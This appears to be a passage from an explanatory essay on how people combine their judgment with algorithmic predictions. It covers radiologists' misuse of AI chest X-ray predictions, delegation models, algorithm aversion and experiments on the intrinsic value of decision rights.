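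The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual measure of how well such estimates separate the sick from the healthy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates had an AUC of 0.88, better than 86% of them. So the radiologists knew something that the AI did not, even though most of them were worse at the task.

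The clinical history brought participants' estimates 4.0% closer to the experts' verdict on average (p < 0.05). The AI's predictions had no significant effect on accuracy, and history and predictions showed no sign of working better together than separately.

Participants took the AI's predictions into account. When they could see the predictions, their estimates were 18.3% closer to them and took about 4% longer to make. A random subset could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the results, so a bonus of that size would probably not have solved the problem.

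The average effect is zero because gains and losses cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its probability was intermediate. The prediction improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. A Bayesian with correct beliefs would show no such losses.

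Seeing the history brought participants' estimates closer to the specialists' verdict by only about one percentage point, on an average distance of 22 points. Even this small benefit is hard to interpret, because the five specialists also read the history before giving their verdict. Reading it would have moved participants closer to the specialists even if it had misled everyone, so some of the benefit comes from how accuracy was measured. This measure also put the AI at a disadvantage, since it never saw the history, yet it still beat most of the participants.

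### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with an equation for how a person revises a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{P(s_A \mid \text{disease})}{P(s_A \mid \text{no disease})} + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *q* is the radiologist's estimate without the AI, $s_A$ is the AI's prediction, and *p* is her estimate after seeing it. The fraction after *b* compares how likely that prediction would be for a sick patient and for a healthy one, and this ratio is how far the prediction should shift the odds. *b* and *d* are how much weight she gives to the AI and to her own information.

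A perfect Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the AI's fraction in light of what she already knows. With automation neglect, *b* is smaller than *d*, and with automation bias it is larger. A person with signal dependence neglect calculates the fraction as if she had never looked at the image.

Estimating the equation requires readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI, of which the experiment supplied 11,420. The researchers fitted three versions:

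| Assumption about the radiologists | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own information (*d*) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| They allow for overlap within each condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They also allow for what other conditions reveal | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The misfit statistic grows as the model's predictions depart from the data. The first version fits much better than the others, which is the evidence for signal dependence neglect. The evidence for automation neglect depends less on the choice of model, since the AI gets too little weight in every row.

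With the weights in the first row, the radiologist with the reassuring notes would move from 20% to about 30%, just below her threshold for ordering a follow-up. If she gave full weight to both sources, she would end at 50%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduced the harm from double counting. Training radiologists to trust the AI more could lead to worse decisions in such cases, unless they also learn to discount what they have already seen.

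A further test groups the readings by the effect that signal dependence neglect should have on them. The changes are differences in the distance between estimate and verdict, which is measured from 0 to 1, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change after seeing the AI | Change for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
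| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists improved only where the theory implies they must. Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to almost exactly zero. The Bayesian is a statistical model that predicts the experts' verdict from the radiologist's own estimates and the AI's output, and its changes add up to an improvement of about 0.08, or a third of the average distance. That figure probably exaggerates the value of the AI, because the model also corrects radiologists whose estimates were too high or too low to begin with.

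When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that they fear lawsuits over missed diseases and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

The averages also don't show how the AI's effect varied between radiologists. About 48% were more accurate with it. Later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, but that radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

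The evidence for the two biases is weaker than the evidence from the simple comparisons between conditions. The researchers did not preregister the updating model, which assumes that a radiologist's slider settings capture everything her reading of the image has in common with the AI's. However, Agarwal and colleagues had found the same two biases in a November 2025 revision, when they estimated a key part of the model with a different machine-learning method.

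### Which X-rays to give to whom

Agarwal and colleagues use these results to apply their rule for selective delegation to the diagnosis of cloudy patches in the lungs. The rule weighs the cost of errors against the cost of labour. They price each human reading at $10, about what they paid. They estimate from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. Nobody knows what a missed diagnosis costs in dollars, so they calculate the best policy for a range of possible costs.

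When a missed diagnosis is valued at less than $100, the AI decides almost every case. At $100, a radiologist's reading pays for itself only if it avoids the equivalent of at least a tenth of a missed diagnosis compared with the AI alone. A reading rarely gains that much, because unassisted radiologists make errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases.

As the cost assigned to a missed diagnosis rises, more cases go to people, but the share levels off at 51%. Most of these cases go to radiologists who do not see the AI's prediction. The rest stay with the AI, however high the cost. When the AI is confident that the lungs are clear, radiologists do better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone does better still, so paying a radiologist to read those cases leads to more errors.

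Having a radiologist read every case alone costs $10 per case in labour. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of that.

If radiologists were Bayesian, the AI would again decide nearly every case when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Above that, the policy would be very different, and many cases would go to radiologists who see the AI's predictions, because they would use them correctly. At $10,000 per missed diagnosis, the AI would still decide 21% of cases, but only to save time, since the radiologist would have made the same decision. Much of the argument for having people and AI work separately therefore depends on errors in reasoning that training might reduce, though the experiment did not test any such training.

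These shares apply to a 2019 network and should not be applied to 2026 systems. A better algorithm would be right more often in the cases that now go to people. Its effect on the radiologists it assists is harder to predict, because that depends on whether the added accuracy comes from facts they had missed.

The policy also treats one condition at a time. If the AI rules out a cloudy patch but a radiologist still has to examine the same image for an enlarged heart, the hospital saves little of her time. The participants saw easy and hard cases mixed together, but a radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI found difficult may notice and read them differently. The specialists' consensus defines the right answer, so a participant who spotted something that most of the five specialists had overlooked counted as wrong. But the main results held under several other standards, including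 one based on the other participants' assessments.

### The same adjustment every time

Knowing something the algorithm doesn't helps people only if they also know when it matters. Jordan Tong and his co-authors studied this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (*Management Science*). They suspected that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight whether or not they have useful private information. They call this naïve advice weighting.

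Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 140 units each of two products, while the algorithm predicts 100 of each. She knows about an advertising campaign that will add 40 sales of the first product, but she has no information about the second that the algorithm lacks, and her forecast of 140 for it is just a worse guess.

| | Algorithm | Manager | Average of the two | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
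| Product with a campaign | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| Ordinary product | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

She splits the difference each time, so she is off by 20 units on both. She follows the algorithm too closely when she has valuable information and not closely enough when she has none. No constant weight would fix both errors. She should start from the algorithm's number and change it only by the campaign's effect.

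Participants in the online experiment predicted demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which made their errors 20% to 61% larger. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced errors by 25%, because participants could better tell when they knew something the algorithm did not. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, and errors fell by 34%.

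The radiologists had also read that the algorithm used only the X-ray, but they still double-counted. This may be because a manager can treat a campaign as a separate item and add it to a forecast, while a radiologist forms one impression from the image and the notes, and may be unable to say how much of it comes from each. If so, telling people what information the algorithm used will help most where their contextual information comes in separate pieces.

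### When the person wants something else

So far the human has wanted the right decision but sometimes reasoned badly. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) instead presents a theoretical model in which the person updates their beliefs perfectly but has different priorities from the organisation. One of its motivating examples is the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports with a high enough risk score go straight to investigation and a social worker decides whether to investigate the others. The worker may know things the algorithm does not, but investigating takes the worker time and effort.

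In the model, the organisation sees the algorithm's probability for a case and either decides directly or leaves the decision to the worker, who also has private information. Say the agency wants an investigation whenever the risk to the child is above 20%, which is right if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation. The worker investigates only above 50%, so the two disagree when the risk is between 20% and 50%.

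Xu proves that the agency gains from delegating only if the worker's information could lead to either decision and if the agency, given the same information, would agree with the worker in both cases. This requires one possible final estimate to lie below both the worker's and the agency's cut-offs, and the other to lie above both.

Suppose the algorithm estimates the risk at 60%. Suppose also that a needless investigation is a loss of one unit and a missed case is a loss of four.

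| Worker's private information | Possible final estimates | Loss if the worker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 55% or 65%, equally likely | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 40% or 80%, equally likely | 0.90 |
| Good | 10% (a third of cases) or 85% | 0.23 |

If the agency decides directly, it investigates everyone, at a loss of 0.40. The poorly informed worker does the same. The moderately informed worker drops the cases at 40%, which the agency would investigate, and the loss more than doubles. Only the well-informed worker improves on the agency's own decision. A better-informed person can therefore make worse decisions from the organisation's point of view, because more knowledge gives the worker more chances to act on different priorities. An agency that is free to keep the decision is never worse off, since it can decline to delegate to the moderately informed worker.

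A rule that a human must always decide removes that freedom. In the example, it raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.90 if the worker is moderately informed. Xu reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, as an obligation to delegate every decision. That is a strong reading, since people can oversee a system without deciding every case. But the problem arises under any arrangement that gives the final decision to someone with different priorities.

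A more informative algorithm can do harm too, even if the agency chooses freely when to delegate. In one example, reports have an average risk of 30%. The worker gets a bad impression of 75% of the families where a child is in danger and of 25% of the others. Without an algorithm, a bad impression raises the worker's risk estimate to 56% and a good one lowers it to 12.5%, so the worker investigates exactly when the agency would want an investigation. The expected loss is 0.475 per report.

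Now the agency introduces an algorithm that correctly divides these reports into two equal groups, with risks of 24% and 36%. In the higher-risk group, the worker still responds to impressions, and the loss is 0.52. In the lower-risk group, a bad impression raises the worker's estimate only to 49%, so the worker would never investigate. The agency has to decide those cases itself, and its best option is to investigate them all, for a loss of 0.76. The average loss rises to 0.64 because the algorithm's information, though accurate, reassures the worker just enough to make the worker's own information useless in half the cases.

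Xu proposes withholding some reassuring information from workers. In this example, the algorithm would never report a risk below 25%, the lowest at which a bad impression still prompts the worker to investigate. That only brings the loss back to 0.475, but with a stronger algorithm the same approach can do better than having no algorithm. The scores workers see would be deliberately imprecise, and Xu asks whether workers would notice and stop trusting them.

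Xu suggests that different priorities explain why people working with algorithms so often disappoint, but the radiology experiment shows that they cannot be the whole explanation. In Xu's model, more information always improves a worker's estimate of the risk on average, and only the decision gets worse. In the experiment, the radiologists' estimates also got worse when the AI was uncertain. The remedy depends on the cause, because teaching people to combine evidence will not help if they understand the evidence and want a different outcome. Xu leaves it to future research to distinguish the two explanations empirically, and the model assumes that the organisation knows the worker's priorities exactly.

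### When automation beats assistance

Whether an algorithm should assist people or replace them depends on how the value of its information compares with the harm people do by misusing it. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of loss such as squared error,

$$\text{gain from assistance} = \text{new information in the prediction} - \text{penalty for misusing it}$$

The first term is what a Bayesian would gain from the prediction given what she already knows. The second is how far the person's decisions fall short of the Bayesian's. The first term can be near zero even for a very accurate algorithm if it repeats what an expert already knows, so the algorithm's score when tested alone is a poor measure of its value as an assistant.

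To put numbers on this, they imagine the evidence about a case as many small cues of equal quality. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. The person's only mistake is signal dependence neglect, so she gives the AI's estimate the weight it would deserve if none of its cues were hers. Let $\tau_0$ be the strength of what everyone knows in advance, $\tau_H$ that of the person's cues and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, where strength means precision, or one divided by the variance of the error. The expected squared errors are

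$$L_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{\text{assisted}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

with $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$. The second term in the last formula is the price of the overlap, and it vanishes when the AI's cues are all new to the person.

The best arrangement changes as the AI improves. The next table gives values calculated from the formulas with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ set to 1, so an AI of strength 1 is exactly as good as the person.

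| Share of AI's cues the person already has | Assistance beats both alone when AI strength is | Full automation is best when AI strength is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 60% | between 0.4 and 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 90% | never | above 1.0 |

When the person already knows less than half of the AI's cues, even a weak AI helps, because most of its information is new to her. When she knows more than half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and the organisation should withhold it until it improves. When the overlap is very high, assistance is never the best option, and the organisation should switch directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone once the AI is better. If the person were Bayesian, assistance would always be at least as good as automation, ignoring the cost of her time.

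The radiology results partly resemble this model. The AI and the radiologists worked from the same image, and assistance produced no average gain even though the AI was better than most of the radiologists. But the model has one arrangement for a whole field, while the best policy for the X-rays used people for about half the cases and the AI for the rest. The model also assumes that people would weigh the AI correctly if there were no overlap, and the radiologists gave it far too little weight. Nobody has yet measured λ in a real profession, so a hospital or a bank cannot know which row of the table applies to it.

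Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. They argue that λ stays roughly constant as an AI improves, because the AI draws new and familiar cues from the same pool in fixed proportions. But in their model, the AI's strength is limited by the total strength of the cues it can access, and automation is the best option only if the AI alone is stronger than the person alone. If the person's knowledge is stronger than all the evidence the AI could ever receive, because much of that knowledge comes from examining the patient or talking to the family, automation never becomes the best option. The conclusion therefore depends on how much contextual information the algorithm cannot access, which can change when an organisation starts to record what its staff previously knew but did not write down.

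## Why people keep control, and what it is worth to them

People often keep a decision for themselves even when an algorithm would do better and they have no information that it lacks. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term *algorithm aversion* for this in 2015. Their participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it perform, even though it forecast better than people did. Antoniou reviews this work in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) and notes that people often abandon an algorithm after it makes a mistake, even if humans make as many mistakes or more.

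In 2018 the same three researchers reported a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it mattered little how large the permitted adjustments were. (Sele and Chugunova's forecasters in Zurich also chose the algorithm somewhat more often when they could adjust it.)

Dietvorst and Bharti later reported that each additional point of error matters less to people as errors grow. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4 points, while a human expert is exactly right half the time and off by 10 points otherwise. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 4 points against 5. But someone who highly values a perfect answer and sees an error of 10 points as hardly worse than one of 4 will choose the expert. That is the right choice if only near-perfect answers are useful to her.

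### Telling the reasons apart

Someone who refuses a better algorithm may underrate it or overrate herself. She may dislike relying on algorithms even when she knows they are better. Or she may want to make the decision herself, whether the alternative is an algorithm or another person.

Let $p_S$ and $p_A$ be the chances of success that she expects from herself and from the algorithm, and *M* the money she gets for a success. Let *d* be her dislike of having an algorithm decide and *v* the value she places on deciding, both in money. She keeps the decision if

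$$p_S M + v > p_A M - d$$

Suppose a success pays €100, and she correctly expects to succeed 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the algorithm. If she refuses to use the algorithm, *v* and *d* must add up to more than €10, but her refusal doesn't show how much of that is dislike and how much is the wish to decide. If she wrongly puts her own chances at 75%, she will refuse even if *v* and *d* are both zero.

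Separating the reasons takes further choices:

| Why she refuses the algorithm | If an equally good human offers to decide instead | If she learns and believes the true success rates | If a human or an algorithm must decide for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrates the algorithm | Accepts | Accepts the algorithm | Prefers the human |
| Overrates herself | Refuses | Accepts the algorithm | No preference |
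| Dislikes algorithms | Accepts | Still refuses | Prefers the human |
| Wants to decide | Refuses | Still refuses | No preference |

Real people can have several of these reasons at once, and telling someone a success rate does not guarantee that she believes it.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) measures how much people want to decide, separately from what they believe about the other decision-maker. The experiment, run in Zurich in 2011 and 2012 mostly with students, involved no algorithm. A participant called the principal started with the right to run a project and could pass that right to another participant, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and set an effort level up to 100, which was also the percentage chance of success. Higher effort cost more.

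The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project, without knowing what effort he had already committed to. If his effort reached her minimum, he got the right to decide. It was therefore in her interest to name the effort at which she valued keeping control and delegating equally, and she did not have to guess what the agent would do.

In one of the ten games, a success paid the principal 220 points if she ran the project and 190 if the agent ran his preferred version. A failure paid 100 points either way. An effort of *E* cost the person in charge $0.01E^2$ points. If the principal kept the project, her best effort was 60, which gave her 136 points on average after costs. Delegating to an agent with effort *e* gave her an average of $100 + 0.9e$ points. A principal interested only in her average earnings should therefore have delegated to anyone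 with an effort of at least 40.

Suppose she insists on 60 instead. At that threshold, her choices amount to two lotteries:

| | If the project succeeds (60%) | If it fails (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lottery (she decides) | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Delegation lottery (the agent decides) | 190 | 100 | 154 |

The delegation lottery pays more whether the project succeeds or fails, yet by naming 60 she has said that the two options are equally good to her. She must therefore value something about deciding enough to make up for the lower payoff.

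In the second part of the experiment, principals put a price on each lottery without learning that it came from their own earlier choices. The price was the *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment a person would accept instead of playing the lottery. The computer then drew a random offer and paid it if it was at least as high as the stated price, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The control premium is

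$$\text{control premium} = CE(\text{delegation lottery}) - CE(\text{control lottery})$$

If the principal in the example would accept 146 points for the delegation lottery and 125 for the control lottery, her premium is 21 points, or 17%. She values both lotteries herself, so the measure accounts for her attitude to risk. It also accounts for generosity or envy, because the lotteries include payments to another participant.

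Those two prices are invented, but the percentage is close to the actual average. The 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, and 83% of them had a positive premium on average. The difference in the lotteries' expected payoffs was only 7.1%. This measure doesn't depend on the pricing task, but it ignores attitudes to risk. By either measure, the right to decide seems to have value.

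Bartling and colleagues also checked other explanations. Principals who were more averse to losses did not have larger premiums. Principals also did not seem to believe that personal involvement brings luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their payoffs. A systematic mistake in setting the threshold is harder to rule out, because the method would record a habit of demanding too much of agents as a value of control. But principals saw both lotteries side by side before confirming their choices and could revise them.

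Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the premium. The researchers take this as a sign that control also matters in large decisions outside the laboratory. The cause of the premium is less clear. If people simply enjoyed deciding, one might expect the enjoyment to be worth about the same at both payoff levels, whereas an error in setting the threshold would grow with the payoffs. But people may care more about deciding when the decision is more important.

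### Paying to choose between shapes

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, offered people algorithms instead of human agents. Their 50 participants in London repeatedly chose between two shapes. A correct choice won £10 in one half of the experiment and avoided a £10 loss in the other. The correct shape was random, so participants were right half the time.

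After 120 practice rounds, participants could hand each choice to an algorithm. They saw the success rate and fee of a different algorithm each time. The algorithms' choices came from a prepared list, so the experiment tested how people respond to a stated success rate, not to a working AI system.

| | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices delegated (50% would have been best) | 28.6% | 29.3% |
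| Kept the choice when delegating was better | 47% | 48% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was better | 5% | 5% |
| Control premium, given true accuracy | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Control premium, given the accuracy they believed they had | £2.50 | £3.53 |

Participants thought they picked the right shape 56.7% of the time. This overconfidence explains about a fifth of the premium for gains and a sixth of the premium for losses. The researchers found no significant difference between gains and losses, though they had considered that people might prefer to delegate when they could lose money, to avoid regretting their own choice.

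The premiums were small in real money, though they look large for choices worth £10. Participants received the average result of ten rounds drawn from 120, so giving up £2.50 in one round cost them about 2 pence in expected earnings. Over the whole experiment, keeping too many choices cost them around 70 pence. The experiment doesn't show whether people would give up a quarter of a real £10 each time.

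The premium calculation also has an error in the opposite direction. According to the paper, participants paid the fee only when the algorithm chose correctly, but the paper's formula subtracts the fee every time. An algorithm with a 90% success rate and a £5 fee was therefore worth £4.50, not the £4 in the paper. If participants understood the rule as described, they gave up more than the researchers calculated.

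Since every adviser was an algorithm, the premium could include a dislike of algorithms as well as a wish to decide. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues that avoids this problem by using human partners. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or their partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. They gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

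### Control when nobody else is involved

People may want to make a decision themselves because they want power over others, want freedom from others' interference, or just like carrying out their own plans. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) tried to separate these motives by repeating the Zurich experiment with students in France and Japan. Some principals could delegate to a human agent and others to a computer program. In a third version, the program made the agent's decisions, but a passive human received the agent's payoff.

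If the alternative is a program that affects nobody else, the principal has no one to rule over and no one to be free from. A premium that remains must have another source, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. Their estimates imply these average premiums, in points:

| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent | 41 | 19 |
| Program, no other person affected | 37 | 41 |
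| Program, on behalf of a passive person | 42 | 31 |

The researchers conclude that self-reliance was the only significant motive in both countries. The French results support this well, because the premium hardly changed between versions. In Japan, the premium was twice as large with a program as with a human agent. The researchers see mild evidence there that people disliked having power over others and did not mind depending on them, but a dislike of programs would also raise the premium when the agent is a program.

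The program chose its effort at random, and participants knew this. The experiment therefore shows that people want to decide even when no other person is involved, but it does not show how they respond to an algorithm that is good at the task. Self-reliance here means whatever the other two motives do not explain, so it would include any systematic mistake in setting the threshold.

### Distrust of AI or a wish to decide

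If people mainly want to decide for themselves, they should refuse to delegate to a better human about as often as to a better algorithm. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The researchers infer that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

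The first half of that inference is sound for these two tasks. If a special dislike or distrust of AI were the main obstacle, participants should have preferred the human agent. The second half needs more evidence, because people who overrate themselves will also refuse both agents. Telling participants how well the agents perform reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a participant can accept that the AI beats most people and still think she is an exception. Overconfidence explained only a small part of the premium for choosing shapes, but it could matter more in hiring, because people have more reason to feel skilled at hiring than at a game of chance.

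Beliefs matter to some extent. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, varied how much money people received for ceding control to an algorithm, and found that information about its performance made them more willing to rely on it. According to Antoniou, participants still used it too little. To show that a wish to decide explains the remaining underuse, an experiment would also have to measure what participants believe about their own performance, as the experiment with the shapes did.

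Antoniou's own experiment removes the wish to decide as a factor. In March 2025, 349 people in the UK judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for each correct judgment. One group read that the answers came from human economists, another that they came from AI chatbots, and a third read nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they rejected from the number they accepted, so scores can range from −5 to +5.

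On questions that required judgment, answers labelled as human scored 0.26 points higher than those labelled as AI (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.9). On questions with a calculable answer, they scored 0.12 points lower (roughly −0.9 to 0.6). Neither difference is significant. These results are consistent with people having no special aversion to AI, but the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect. People who dislike AI may also accept its answers when they earn money for judging them correctly. The experiment does not measure how much people value making a decision, because nobody had to give one up.

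Antoniou also proposes a way to tell wrong beliefs from dislike. In her model, the gap between how people rate a human's work and an algorithm's work of the same apparent quality is

$$w\,(\mu_H - \mu_A) + (c_A - c_H)$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_A$ are the abilities people expect of humans and algorithms, $c_H$ and $c_A$ are their dislike of each, and *w* is the weight they give to those expectations instead of to the work itself. If quality is easy to see, *w* is close to zero and only dislike can produce a gap. Suppose people expect humans to be 10 points better and dislike algorithms by 4 points. The gap is then 9 points when *w* is 0.5 and 4 points when *w* is zero.

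She expected the calculable questions to make quality easier to see. But participants judged 1.18 fewer answers correctly on the calculable questions than on the questions of judgment, so the calculations were probably harder for them. Even if a gap had appeared between the two sets of questions, comparing them might not have shown what caused it.

A wish to decide for oneself does not always explain why people prefer humans to algorithms. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should decide in ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. A wish to keep control cannot explain this, because respondents would not be deciding in either case. The choices were hypothetical and respondents may have doubted that the algorithms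 were any good, but the results suggest that people object more when an algorithm would make decisions about them than when it could do their work for them.

People do not always prefer humans to machines for moral decisions. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech (2026, *Trusting machines with morality*) found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human. However, Antoniou cites an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people hesitated to delegate moral decisions to a machine.

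Some people are willing to give up control. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most delegated from the start if the algorithm maximised the expected payoff. Noticeably fewer did so if it followed their own preferences, as estimated from their earlier choices. Perhaps people who choose a simple rule they understand still feel that they are making the decision.

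The value of control depends on what the decision is about. Schaap studied this in 2025 with a conjoint-choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once and researchers infer from the choices how much each difference matters. Both the amount of control they kept and the benefits of automation affected the 841 participants' choices, but participants weighed the two differently in financial and romantic decisions. The premium people place on control when playing for points in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to what control is worth to a patient or an investor.

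Distrust may also return once people use a system and see it fail. Participants in the hiring and forecasting experiments learned how well the agents performed, but an employee sees particular mistakes. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that people struggle to evaluate AI systems that make forecasting errors. Their preregistered study of 611 people examines whether the type of error matters and whether people keep their decisions about separate tasks independent. If they do not, a loan officer who has seen an AI system write a bad letter might trust its credit scores less, even if the two tasks are unrelated. Telling employees the system's success rate once would then not be enough to keep their trust.

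The evidence that people care more about making decisions themselves than about avoiding AI is fairly good when the decision is initially theirs and they know how well the AI performs. The evidence is weak when an algorithm will judge them or when they have just watched it make a mistake.

### Whether the premium belongs in welfare

Suppose a woman earns €100 from a decision she makes herself and would earn €110 if an algorithm made it. If her control premium is 16.7%, as in Zurich, she will refuse any algorithm that earns her less than €116.70. Forcing her to use the €110 algorithm makes her €10 richer. If the premium measures a real loss, she is €6.70 worse off overall, but if it is a mistake, she is €10 better off. An algorithm that earns her €125 makes her better off in both cases, by €8.30 or €25. Counting the premium as a real loss therefore raises the amount an algorithm must earn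 to make her better off, but it doesn't rule out automation.

One reason to count control as part of people's welfare is that economists normally accept what people will pay for as a sign of what they value, without asking them to justify it. The principals in Zurich confirmed their choices after seeing the consequences, and those who placed a high premium on control in some games tended to do so in others. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that people value things more when they have chosen them, so £100 won through their own choice may satisfy them more than £110 won through someone else's. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that people were less interested in automating a task if they expected automation to make their lives less fulfilling, which is a loss even if it doesn't affect their earnings.

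The argument that the premium is a mistake starts from the same experiment with shapes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people learn to value choice because it usually gets them something that suits them better or teaches them something useful. Choosing between two random shapes without feedback offers neither benefit. If people keep control there out of habit, they are following a rule of thumb where it no longer works, and they might change their minds if someone pointed this out.

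The researchers reply that participants knew what they were doing, because on average they accurately estimated how often they had delegated well. But individuals' estimates correlated only modestly with their actual performance (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains). A better test would show people how much their choices had cost them in total and let them choose again. If they still paid to decide for themselves, it would be hard to call the premium a mistake. Either way, the part of the premium that comes from overconfidence should not count toward the value of control, since it rests on a false belief.

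The two views also imply different policies. If the premium is a genuine preference, letting people choose is better than forcing them to use the algorithm, because those who benefit from it on balance will accept it anyway. If the premium is a mistake, forcing them can make them better off, although explaining what they lose by keeping control might achieve the same with less coercion.

Forced automation would also suit some people. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp find options that a person likes equally, then measure how much she would pay to choose between them herself. The choice has no practical benefit, so any payment reflects how much she values choosing itself. Most participants value it, but a substantial minority would rather not choose. A rule that people must always decide for themselves makes that minority worse off.

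The argument for counting the control premium as a benefit is strongest when the person who keeps control also bears the resulting losses. When a loan officer or a judge keeps control, the losses fall mostly on others. In the loan example at the start, keeping the officer in charge would be justified only if making the decisions were worth more than €45 per application to her. The bank could ask how much of her salary she would give up to keep making them, and it would probably be far less than that. If applicants want a human to decide, the value they place on it would also count in favor of keeping her in charge.

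She may not need full control to be satisfied, though. If being allowed to make small adjustments gives people most of what they want, as the 2018 experiments suggest, the bank could let her change each score by a few points. It would then have to check whether her adjustments cost more than they are worth to her.

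## Allocating scarce resources and income

A child-protection office with staff for a fixed number of visits must drop one family from its list for each one it adds, whereas a bank can approve one more loan without refusing another applicant. The right decision about one family therefore depends on who else is waiting, and even an accurate prediction for each family may not produce a good list.

### Four families and two visits

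Suppose the office receives reports about four families and can visit two. The numbers are invented.

| Family | Risk of harm without a visit | Risk with a visit | Benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| D | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

An algorithm that predicts risk perfectly would send the visits to A and B, preventing 0.15 cases of harm on average. Visiting C and D would prevent 0.40, and choosing two families at random would prevent 0.275, so in this example a perfect ranking by risk does worse than chance. Family A may be in so much trouble that one visit changes little, while a visit to C can solve most of that family's problem.

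Let $r_i(0)$ be person *i*'s risk without help and $r_i(1)$ the risk with it. The benefit of helping is

$$b_i = r_i(0) - r_i(1)$$

and an office with *K* places prevents the most harm by giving them to the *K* people with the largest $b_i$. Ranking people by $r_i(0)$ produces the same list if those at higher risk also gain more, for example because a visit halves everyone's risk. Nobody can gain more than the risk they face, however. A low risk is therefore a sound reason to skip a family, but a high risk is not enough to justify a visit.

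Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because the office never sees the same family both with and without a visit. Ideally, the office would assign some visits at random.

The fixed budget also changes the value of an override. An official who replaces A with C gains 25 points but gives up 5, so she will overestimate the benefit if she thinks only about the family she is adding.

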